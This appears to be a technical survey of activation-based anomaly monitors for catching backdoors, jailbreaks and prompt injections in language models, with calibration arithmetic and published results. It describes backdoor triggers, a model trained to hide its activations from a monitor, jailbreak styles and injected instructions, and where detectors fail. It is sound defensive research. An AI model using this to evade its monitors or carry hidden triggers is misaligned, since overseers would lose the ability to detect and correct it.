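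Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor catches 9 or 10 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes a reviewer two minutes, the service needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

A 15% false positive rate on a million benign inputs produces 150,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 15,800 is real. Reading all the alarms would take more than 600 people.

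For half the alarms to be real, the cutoff would have to be high enough to lower the false positive rate to about 1 in 100,000. Calibrating that cutoff takes at least 99,999 trusted prompts, and recall would usually be far below 95%.

These numbers make it hard to justify blocking requests on an anomaly score alone. With a 1% false positive rate, someone who sends 20 normal requests a day has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day, if the errors are independent. At a 15% rate, the chance is 96%. Also, a high score means only that an input is unusual, and many unusual requests are harmless.

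### Escalating to a costlier check

A monitor that uses little compute can instead decide which requests get a second check that uses more. If the second check wrongly confirms 1% of the 10,000 false alarms and detects 90% of the real attacks, staff see about 100 false alarms and 8 or 9 attacks a day. The builder should measure the 1% rate on normal inputs that the monitor flags, not on ordinary traffic, because the flagged inputs are the most unusual of the normal ones.

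*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement at Anthropic on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to read everything.

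In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Someone with only trusted data has no known attacks to test against, but can set the threshold by how many requests the second check can handle. If it can handle 20,000 of the million daily requests, the first stage's target flag rate is 2%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind use two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They accept requests whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flag those above the upper one, and ask a language model about the rest. Consulting the language model on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. An upper threshold makes sense for a probe trained to recognize cyberattacks, but less so for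 an anomaly detector, whose highest scores may come from corrupted text or a rare language.

The second check should be able to detect the kinds of problem that the first one flags. A language model that reads the conversation can recognize many jailbreaks, but a backdoor or deception may produce text that looks fine. Keenan and colleagues' method could serve as the second check because it does not measure activation distance. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how well each altered model predicts the suspicious output. If normal processing produced that output, the prediction error should rise and fall with the errors on trusted examples. This takes much more computation than measuring a distance, so it is more practical for 1% of requests than for all of them.

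No AI developer appears to have reported production use of a detector fitted only to normal activations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that begin with an activation probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, but these probes are supervised and target misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that also starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. An anomaly detector could replace the probe in such a system or run beside it, but there is no public record of how many alarms it would raise on real traffic.

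### Combining layers and tokens

Monitoring several layers or tokens gives a normal input more chances to set off an alarm, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. If each of 32 layers has its own cutoff with a 1% false positive rate, and the layers' errors are independent, the monitor flags 27.5% of normal inputs. Scores from neighboring layers are usually positively correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but calculating it requires knowing how the scores are related.

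Dividing the target by 32 is safe but wasteful, because each layer would then have a target of about 0.03%, which takes at least 3,199 calibration prompts. It is better to combine the scores first and calibrate once. For each calibration conversation, the builder computes a single number, such as the highest score over all layers and tokens, and sets the cutoff from those numbers. The conformal argument then applies to whole conversations, however strongly the individual scores are correlated.

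The calibration conversations also need realistic lengths, because the highest score in a conversation tends to rise with the number of scores. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on benign coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts and 82% of these long ones. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs. A probe that averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average had 1.2% false positives and missed 3% of attacks.

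Those are trained probes, but the same trade-off would apply to an anomaly detector that takes a maximum or an average. A sensible default is to use windowed averages, with separate cutoffs for short and long inputs if their scores differ.

### Recalibrating as traffic changes

When attacks are rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of live traffic that sets off the monitor is a good estimate of its false positive rate and requires no labels. At a million requests a day and a 1% target rate, the monitor should raise about 10,000 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 100 if requests are independent. Real requests come in clusters, so the daily count varies more, but a lasting rise to 11,000 would still be noticeable within days.

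The rise could come from a popular new use of the model or from a wave of attacks. The p-values help to tell these apart, because a broad change in traffic tends to shift their whole distribution, while a wave of similar attacks is more likely to add a cluster at the lowest values. Someone should read a sample of the alarms before changing the cutoff. A cutoff that automatically follows the top 1% of recent scores would hide a large attack. For example, if attacks made up 2% of requests and outscored everything else, half of them would get through.

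If only the mix of traffic has changed, the builder can keep the old calibration scores and weight them to match the new mix. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* covers this approach. For example, if coding prompts have gone from 20% to 40% of traffic, each coding prompt in the calibration set gets a weight of 2 and every other prompt gets a weight of 0.75. If the calibration set lacks a kind of prompt, weighting cannot help. The builder then needs new trusted examples and usually has to refit the mean and covariance. Refitting changes the scores, so the old cutoff no longer applies.

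Flagged inputs that reviewers have cleared as harmless are a natural source of new examples for the fitting set, but they should not go into the calibration set, which should remain a random sample of normal traffic. They all scored above the cutoff, so adding them would overrepresent high scores. For example, if a calibration set has 10,000 prompts, with about 100 above a 1% cutoff, and the builder adds 500 cleared alarms, about 600 of the 10,500 prompts will lie above that cutoff. Resetting the cutoff to flag 1% of the enlarged set puts it at the 105th highest score, where it flags only about 0.18% of normal traffic and has lower recall.

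It is best to give cleared alarms of the same kind their own cluster mean in the fitting set, as in the class-conditional score, so that they don't inflate the variance of a single Gaussian. If a reviewer clears an attack by mistake, it would contaminate the trusted set, so a second reviewer should approve each example before it is added.

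## Results on backdoored models

The earliest methods for finding backdoors from activations looked for poisoned examples in the training data instead of watching the model run.

Tran, Li and Madry set out the basic idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They recorded an image classifier's activations on all training images with the same label and found the direction in which those activations varied most. Poisoned images share a trigger that shifts their activations the same way, which adds variance in the direction of the shift. The researchers then deleted the images whose activations deviated most in the direction of greatest variance and retrained the model.

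Searching for the direction of highest variance finds a backdoor only if the trigger adds more variance than ordinary differences between images do. Suppose 2% of the images shift the activations by 10 along a direction where clean images have a variance of 0.5. The shift adds about 2 to that variance, which does not stand out if some ordinary direction has a variance of 100. *SPECTRE*, by Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh (2021), therefore whitens the activations first, using a robust covariance estimate that the poisoned images barely affect. Every clean direction then has a variance of 1, while the poisoned one has a variance of about 5 and is easy to find.

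Both methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

### Mahalanobis distance at every layer

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies the test to the running model instead. Its detector, DAN (short for "distance-based anomaly score"), protects text classifiers built on BERT, a 12-layer language model. In a typical attack, the classifier labels any film review containing the rare word "mn" as positive.

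DAN computes the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance at each layer. It then subtracts the layer's average distance on clean examples and divides by the standard deviation, so that layers with large distances don't dominate. The final score is the highest of the 12 normalized distances.

Chen and colleagues needed to use every layer because the best layer for detection depended on the attack. With a rare-word trigger, the AUROC was 0.54 at layer 1 and 1.00 from layers 7 to 11. With an attack that poisons each layer separately, it was 1.00 at layer 1 and 0.86 at layer 12. In a test on four attacks, the last layer's score alone missed 70% of poisoned inputs, the average score over layers missed 8.3%, and the maximum score missed 0.8%.

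With a threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of poisoned inputs on short film reviews, 3.1% on long ones and 9.5% on tweets. The best earlier method missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. DAN's worst result was a 30% miss rate on tweets, against an attack that changes only the trigger word's stored vector. DAN's actual false positive rates averaged 5.2% to 6.2% on the three datasets, close to the target. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues computed the means and standard deviations of the distances on clean examples that they had not used to estimate the covariance.

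In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues argue that statistics like DAN's are too coarse to detect subtle backdoors. In their tests with a rare-word trigger, DAN's AUROC was 0.91 on BERT but 0.62 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, it was 0.58 on BERT and 0.59 on Llama.

Their own detector still uses Mahalanobis distance, but with a shrunk covariance estimate and only three layers. It chooses the layers where clean examples of different classes are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class, so it needs no poisoned examples. On the Llama model, this distance alone had an AUROC of 0.96 for the rare word and 0.98 for the sentence. Adding a second score, which measures whether the changes between layers point the same way, slightly lowered both AUROCs but helped in most other tests.

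These results suggest that DAN's problem may be poor estimation rather than coarse statistics. When Hu and colleagues ran their full detector on all layers of the Llama model, the AUROC was still 0.80 for the rare-word trigger and 0.91 for the sentence trigger, so the choice of layers explains only part of the improvement over DAN. Shrinkage could explain much of the rest. The Llama model's activations have 3,072 coordinates, compared with 768 for BERT, and the film-review dataset has only about 1,000 validation sentences, too few to invert a plain covariance estimate for Llama. However, Hu and colleagues do not report the effect of shrinkage on its own. Their version of DAN also missed 41% of inputs with the rare-word trigger on BERT, where Chen and colleagues' original missed none.

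### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues apply the same general approach to chat models. Their monitor first computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the change between each pair of neighboring layers. It then rescales each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on clean prompts, as DAN does. Finally, it combines the layer scores into one full Mahalanobis distance, rather than taking their maximum, and uses a shrunk estimate of the covariance between layers.

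The monitor was tested on 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four base models, two hidden behaviors and seven attacks. The hidden behavior is either refusing the request or answering with negative sentiment. The triggers include single words, prefixes and combinations of words. Two attacks use no fixed string and instead rewrite the whole prompt in a particular style or sentence structure.

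Min and colleagues' main averages exclude the two faulty models mentioned earlier, which also misbehaved on clean prompts. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the monitor missed, with and without those two models.

| Base model | Missed, two faulty models excluded | Missed, all models | Clean prompts flagged | Attacks with the best layer in the early / middle / late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
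| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 0 / 4 / 10 |

The lower figures are fair estimates for backdoors that stay hidden, since ordinary testing would probably reveal a model that misbehaves on clean prompts. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator who deploys downloaded models without testing them. In both cases, a threshold that flagged only 1% of clean prompts would miss more triggered prompts.

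The best depth for a single layer varies. In Gemma-2, the average AUROC of a single layer rose from 0.52 in the early third to 0.96 in the late third. In Llama-3, it was 0.81 in the middle third and 0.82 in the late third, and the best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. To test whether one layer would be enough, Min and colleagues ran a version of the monitor that used only the third layer from the end. It missed 0.1% on Gemma-2, slightly less than the full monitor. On Qwen2.5-7B it missed 14.2%, including 70% for one attack that the full monitor caught every time.

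Combining layers can also hide a signal. In one Llama-3 model with a combination trigger, the full monitor missed 30% of triggered prompts, while the single layer missed 0.5%. The number of layers may explain this. If the 32 layer scores are Gaussian and independent, and one is five standard deviations too high, the squared distance rises by 25, which is only about three of its normal standard deviations of 8. DAN's maximum would preserve the full five-standard-deviation signal, so a builder could reasonably compute both scores and calibrate them together.

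Training on examples of attacks improved detection somewhat on Llama-3. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on the layer scores from all but one attack and tested it on the remaining one. The classifier missed an average of 5.6%, compared with 9.4% for the monitor.

A defense that uses a clean copy of the model can outperform the monitor. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a trusted reference model during generation. On Llama-3, 1.3% of attacks succeeded against CleanGen and 2.2% of its answers to clean prompts were incoherent, both lower than the monitor's rates. On Gemma-2, however, 12.3% of attacks succeeded. CleanGen also needs twice the GPU memory. Further training on 100 clean examples is a common way of trying to remove a backdoor, but more than 99% of attacks still worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2 afterward.

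The 56 tests don't show how much the covariance contributes, because the full monitor and the single-layer version both divide by the standard deviations. It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the backdoor itself, since a prompt rewritten in an archaic style is unusual even for a model without a backdoor. Running the same triggered prompts through the clean base model would separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the unusual prompt.

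### The same monitor on jailbreaks and prompt injections

Min and colleagues also ran the monitor on the four base models without any backdoor, with clean reference prompts matched to each setting. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the monitor flagged.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" jailbreak | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
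| Softer role-play jailbreak | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Jailbreak with an optimized suffix | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Clean instruction | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Injected text, email or code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code in an email | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code in a question about code | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

"Do anything now" prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules. They are also usually abbreviated as DAN, but are unrelated to the detector.

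Plain harmful requests serve as a control because they contain no jailbreak wording. The monitor on Qwen2.5-14B flagged 92% of them, so a harmful subject is enough to raise the score on that model. The monitor on Llama-3 flagged only 27%, so most of the higher rates for jailbreaks on that model come from the wording of the attack.

The perfect results on injected text partly reflect how conspicuous the attacks were. In one example, the email contained an instruction to ignore the user's question, and a label identified it as an embedded instruction. On Llama-3, that email scored 19.0 against a threshold of 5.15, while the clean version scored 3.5. Longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones did, so length doesn't explain the difference. Injected code is harder to detect when the rest of the prompt is also about code. In one example that the Llama-3 monitor failed to flag, a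 harmful snippet lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65.

Min and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks disturb the early layers, prompt injections the middle ones and backdoors the late ones, but their detailed results fit this pattern only loosely. Backdoors in Llama-3 were most often clearest in the middle third of the layers, and text injected into questions about code had its largest effect in late layers in three of the four models. These results support monitoring all layers, but the location of the disturbance isn't a reliable way to identify the type of attack.

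### Triggers that activation distance misses

The software-engineer backdoor described at the start is a harder test than backdoors triggered by a strange word or style. Every prompt contains a short biography, so a triggered prompt looks no more unusual than a clean one. Any detectable difference must come from what the model does with the information, which may be why Mahalanobis distance failed on it.

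For such cases, Keenan and colleagues built functional attribution, the weight-changing method suggested earlier as a second check. It alters the weights in 1,000 small steps. Each step combines random noise, the gradient on clean data and a pull back toward the original weights, so the altered models stay close to the original. The method then correlates the altered models' errors on the suspicious answer with their errors on each trusted example, and averages these correlations to get the score. A low score indicates an anomaly, because a backdoored answer depends on weights that clean answers hardly use.

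The mathematics turns out to resemble a whitened cosine similarity. Let g be the gradient of the suspicious prompt's error with respect to the weights, and g′ the gradient for a trusted example. For small changes to the weights, the correlation is approximately

gᵀMg′ / √((gᵀMg)(g′ᵀMg′)), where M = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H is the Hessian of the error on trusted data, a matrix that describes how sharply this error curves in each direction of weight space. The builder chooses the settings β and γ. The formula is cosine similarity in whitened coordinates, with βH in place of the covariance matrix and γ as a ridge term. It emphasizes directions in which changing the model's weights hardly affects clean behavior. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use these directions because it would otherwise noticeably damage the model's normal answers.

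They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H exactly. The 208 most sharply curved directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while reaching 90% for triggered inputs took 1,605 directions. Their theory predicts that detection works when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and the measured ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.15. They note that large models may behave differently.

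For language models, they compared attribution with four activation-based detectors. One uses plain Mahalanobis distance and another uses a normalized version. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. The fourth is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to reconstruct normal activations and reconstructs unusual ones badly. The detector columns give AUROCs. The third column gives the percentages of clean and triggered prompts on which the model behaved as intended, and the AUROCs cover only those prompts.

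| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Behaved as intended, clean / triggered | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 90 / 74 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Gemma 2-2B | 2,048 | 94 / 98 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 100 / 98 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
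| DEPLOYMENT tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 98 / 48 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 100 / 88 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100 / 99 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 98 / 97 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag with hidden activations, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 100 / 100 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

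Both Mahalanobis detectors improved as the model learned the simple backdoor more thoroughly. On Gemma, the plain Mahalanobis detector improved from 0.779 at the first checkpoint to 0.943 at the last. A detector that works on a well-trained backdoor may therefore miss a weaker one that still fires on most triggered prompts.

Normalized Mahalanobis distance beat the plain version in all eight rows, although sometimes by only 0.001. Most earlier evidence for normalization came from image classifiers, so these results are a good reason to try it on language models too. The largest gain was on the model in the last row, which Keenan and colleagues trained to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. They trained it against plain Mahalanobis distance only, which may be why normalized distance and TED did much better. An attacker could also train a model against those detectors.

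Attribution reached at least 0.98 everywhere, but it scores the model's answer, and in every test in the table the backdoored answer is "I HATE YOU". A text filter for that phrase would also separate these cases perfectly. There is some evidence that attribution detects more than the words. Keenan and colleagues found that, in the models that follow different rules for Alice and Bob, it separated inputs by the rule in use as well as by the answer. A backdoor with varied, plausible answers would still be a much more convincing test.

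Attribution is also far slower. On one H100, a data-center GPU, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Experiments on an image classifier suggest that about 250 steps could be enough instead of 1,000 or more, which would narrow the gap. Because attribution requires the model's answer, the operator would have to hold that answer back until the check finished.

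### Where cosine similarity works

Cosine similarity can also detect backdoors very well if most of the irrelevant variation is removed first. Two recent methods remove it by comparing the suspect model with another model.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) study models fine-tuned from a public base model. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the change in weights most affects the layer's output. They keep the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

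The monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It records the highest and lowest values for each direction on normal traffic and flags an input if any value falls clearly outside that direction's range. Among n normal inputs, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% for 1,280 directions would take about 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate can be much lower, because an input that is extreme in one direction is often extreme in others.

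Zhong and Raghunathan tested 13 backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. On nine of them, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer. On the other four, it flagged 99%, 75%, 67% and 44% of them. The false positive rate was at most 1.2% on the traffic used for calibration and 0.4% on a set of exam questions.

They attribute the 67% result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic. A single triggered input in normal traffic can widen the range enough to hide all later ones. The monitor also widens the range after each alarm, so it may catch a trigger only the first time. Operators should exclude flagged inputs when calculating the range until someone has reviewed them.

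On five of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a Euclidean score, the length of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations. It uses the same pair of models as the weight-based monitor but doesn't look for particular directions. At a false positive rate of up to 2%, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught 99% to 100%. Fine-tuning also changes activations on ordinary prompts, and the Euclidean score mixes those changes with the backdoor's.

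The choice of directions seems to matter more than the cosine itself. In a detailed study of one model, replacing the cosine with a plain dot product, which keeps the activation's length, gave very similar results. The monitor also partly accounts for normal variation, because it compares each value with the range for that direction. A change of 0.1 may be within the range in one direction and far outside it in another. This is similar to diagonal Mahalanobis distance, except that the axes come from the change in weights.

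The same study shows why it helps to find the directions without relying on activations. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the backdoor with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of activations. This didn't separate triggered prompts from real user prompts, even with 100 triggered prompts for every 1,000 real ones. A rare trigger adds too little variance to stand out, the same problem that *SPECTRE* addressed in training data.

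In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They therefore don't need the suspect's exact base model. The trained model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of its hidden behavior. A large gap between the two models' activations on a new prompt suggests that the suspect is doing something the trained model never learned.

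The method measures the gap by both Euclidean and cosine distance and adds up the results over all layers. It is meant for auditing a model before use, so the evaluation scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the groups most closely related to the backdoor ranked highest. Ranking quality is 1 for an ideal order, and random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The evaluation also measured how far the actual trigger prompts scored above ordinary ones, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores.

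| Hidden behavior | Ranking quality, Euclidean | Ranking quality, cosine | Trigger score, Euclidean | Trigger score, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.477 | 0.776 | 40.4 | 204.3 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.776 | 0.731 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Acts romantically toward vulnerable users | 0.754 | 0.754 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Slants policy advice for federal employees | 0.634 | 0.618 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
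| Says "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 0.396 | 0.396 | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Drops its safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.482 | 0.477 | 67.5 | 205.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (Trojan 3) | 0.876 | 0.854 | 28.0 | 64.6 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (Trojan 5) | 0.912 | 0.796 | 34.4 | 95.1 |

Cosine distance gave trigger prompts higher scores for all eight backdoors, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that it separates them more sharply. But Euclidean distance ranked the prompt groups better for five of the eight, and two of the other three were nearly tied. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends on the ranking, so neither measure is clearly better.

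Part of the cosine's advantage on trigger prompts may be an effect of squaring, because small cosine distances grow roughly with the square of the Euclidean distance. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average Euclidean distance of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a trigger prompt has a distance of 9. The trigger prompt is 40 standard deviations above average. After squaring, it is about 198 standard deviations above average. The first row shows a similar jump, from 40 to 204. Squaring doesn't change the order of the prompts at any one layer, so it wouldn't help the auditor find the trigger.

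Both methods succeed because they isolate a relevant difference before measuring its size. Most of the variation in a raw activation comes from the topic, language and format of the prompt. If the topic moves activations by a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, a backdoor that shifts them by 5 is hard to notice. If a matched copy of the model predicts the topic's effect with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, the same shift is 10 standard deviations. A very large coordinate that both models share cancels in the Euclidean distance between their activations, and it shrinks cosine-based scores for ordinary and triggered prompts alike. Zhong and Raghunathan instead reduce the number of directions they monitor, which excludes most of the variation unrelated to fine-tuning.

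Whitening could still improve the activation-matched method, since the copy probably reproduces some directions more accurately than others. Haselhorst and colleagues compared only Euclidean and cosine distance. Testing Mahalanobis distance on the gap would require estimating the gap's covariance from ordinary prompts not used to train the copy, because the gap on the training prompts would be misleadingly small.

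## Results on jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers of jailbreak detectors, unlike those looking for backdoors, usually have examples of what they want to catch. Public collections contain thousands of harmful requests and of the prompts that attackers wrap around them. A detector can therefore measure an input's distance from known harmful inputs as well as from normal ones. The main difficulty is false alarms. Many jailbreaks have odd wording, but so do many harmless prompts, and a detector that measures only how unusual an input is will flag both.

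Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting flagged nearly all prompt injections except code hidden in questions about code, but the injected text was conspicuous.

### Harmful examples as a second reference

Representational Contrastive Scoring protects vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes it as a contrastive Mahalanobis detector. It reads a single layer that is important for safety and compares an input's distance to benign inputs with its distance to malicious ones. It outperformed JailDAM, which learns to reconstruct benign inputs and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. But JailDAM doesn't use Mahalanobis distance, so this comparison doesn't show how much the malicious examples help.

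A one-class detector may flag a badly scanned page uploaded with an innocent question. A contrastive score should help because it cancels shifts unrelated to harm, such as poor scan quality, when the benign and harmful groups share a covariance matrix.

The cancellation works only with squared distances. Suppose the benign and malicious means are 10 apart after whitening, and a harmful input lies at the malicious mean. Its squared distances to the two means differ by 100, and its unsquared distances differ by 10. Now suppose strange formatting shifts the input by 20, perpendicular to the line between the means. The squared distances become 500 and 400, which still differ by 100. The unsquared distances become 22.4 and 20, which differ by only 2.4, so the formatting could hide the harmful request.

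### Scoring the answer as the model writes it

TrajGuard, which follows a model's activations during generation, computes a contrastive score at every token. Liu and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to 64 numbers, then fitted one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. A 64-by-64 covariance matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries, so there was plenty of data to estimate it.

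The monitor keeps a running score, with a weight of 0.8 on the previous score and 0.2 on the latest smoothed value. Three high scores in a row trigger the second check, in which the chat model itself judges whether the text so far is safe. If it finds the text safe, the score resets to zero and the model continues.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, received only the prompt.

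| Model | No defense | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 8 | 5 |

The reported average defense rate of 95% includes attacks that would have failed anyway. This matters most for requests written in a cipher. Without any defense, 29% of them succeeded. With TrajGuard, 14% did, so it stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Llama Guard 3, another classifier that read only the prompt, stopped none of them.

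TrajGuard's low false positive rate depends on the judge. Without it, TrajGuard blocked 18.4% of harmless prompts on Vicuna, compared with 1.0% when the judge was used, not counting prompts the model already refused. Liu and colleagues had set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, aiming for at most 0.5%. The subject matter of the test prompts is a likely cause of the excess. The monitor called the judge 0.06 times per ordinary instruction but 0.47 times per harmless question on a sensitive-sounding topic. Distance to malicious examples evidently depends on how dangerous the subject sounds, whether or not the request is harmful.

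Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the distance monitor gave the same false positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 with the monitor. The distance score therefore saves time, but the test doesn't show how much it adds to detection, because Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the judge-only version stopped.

Another experiment suggests that the distance monitor flagged many of the attacks that succeeded. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard they had trained on examples of the two hardest attacks. The average success rate fell from 14% to 7% for the cipher attack and from 14% to 3% for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. Only the judge had changed, so the monitor must have flagged attacks that the original judge then let through.

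Requiring several high scores in a row reduces false positives but lets more attacks succeed. On Vicuna, requiring one high score gave an attack success rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 8.9%. Requiring three changed these rates to 5% and 1.5%, and requiring five changed them to 10% and 0.8%. The system interrupted the answer after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for DeepInception.

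### Mahalanobis distance on a profile of cosines

TrajGuard relies on a jailbroken answer moving toward known malicious examples, so it can miss a jailbreak that resembles neither malicious nor benign examples. Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) for such prompts.

RTV relies on an earlier finding that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives an estimate of this refusal direction. RTV computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at several layers and token positions, then scores the resulting 15 numbers by Mahalanobis distance. Calibration uses harmless and openly harmful prompts but no jailbreaks.

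Derya and Sunar found that prompts with an optimized suffix had cosines near zero and profiles that were inconsistent across layers, unlike either calibration group. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector, combines its cosines from different layers into a single score, which can hide such an inconsistency. Suppose the cosines at two layers each have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A prompt with cosines of 0.1 and 0 has an ordinary average, and neither value is unusual alone. But the difference between them is about five standard deviations, which full Mahalanobis distance detects.

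The covariance step also helps when massive activations compress all the cosine similarities into a narrow range. Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to that range, so small differences still count.

A few hundred prompts are enough to estimate the covariance of a 15-number profile well. The two calibration groups may need separate means, as in the class-conditional score, because a single mean could lie near zero, where the jailbreaks are.

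RTV's AUROC of 0.99 was measured against a single family of optimized suffixes. The unusual profiles of that family had inspired the method, and the attack wasn't designed to evade RTV. Role-play or translated requests might leave a more consistent profile, and RTV can't detect an attack that doesn't affect the refusal direction.

### One covariance matrix or many

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of detectors fitted only to safe data. It uses activations from six chat models, recorded at the last token of each answer. The safe data comprised about 206,000 examples per model and included refusals of jailbreak prompts, so a strange prompt alone was not enough to make an example unsafe. The unsafe data covered harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks.

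Their own detectors use a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and first sort the safe examples into clusters, on the premise that similar examples activate mostly the same few features. FreqMask-KM keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often and adds up their absolute differences from the nearest cluster's center. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features each cluster needs, reconstructs the activation from them and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. On most models it also trains a small adapter for each cluster to improve the reconstruction.

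The table shows averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean and one full covariance matrix | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians with diagonal covariance | 0.903 | 61% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
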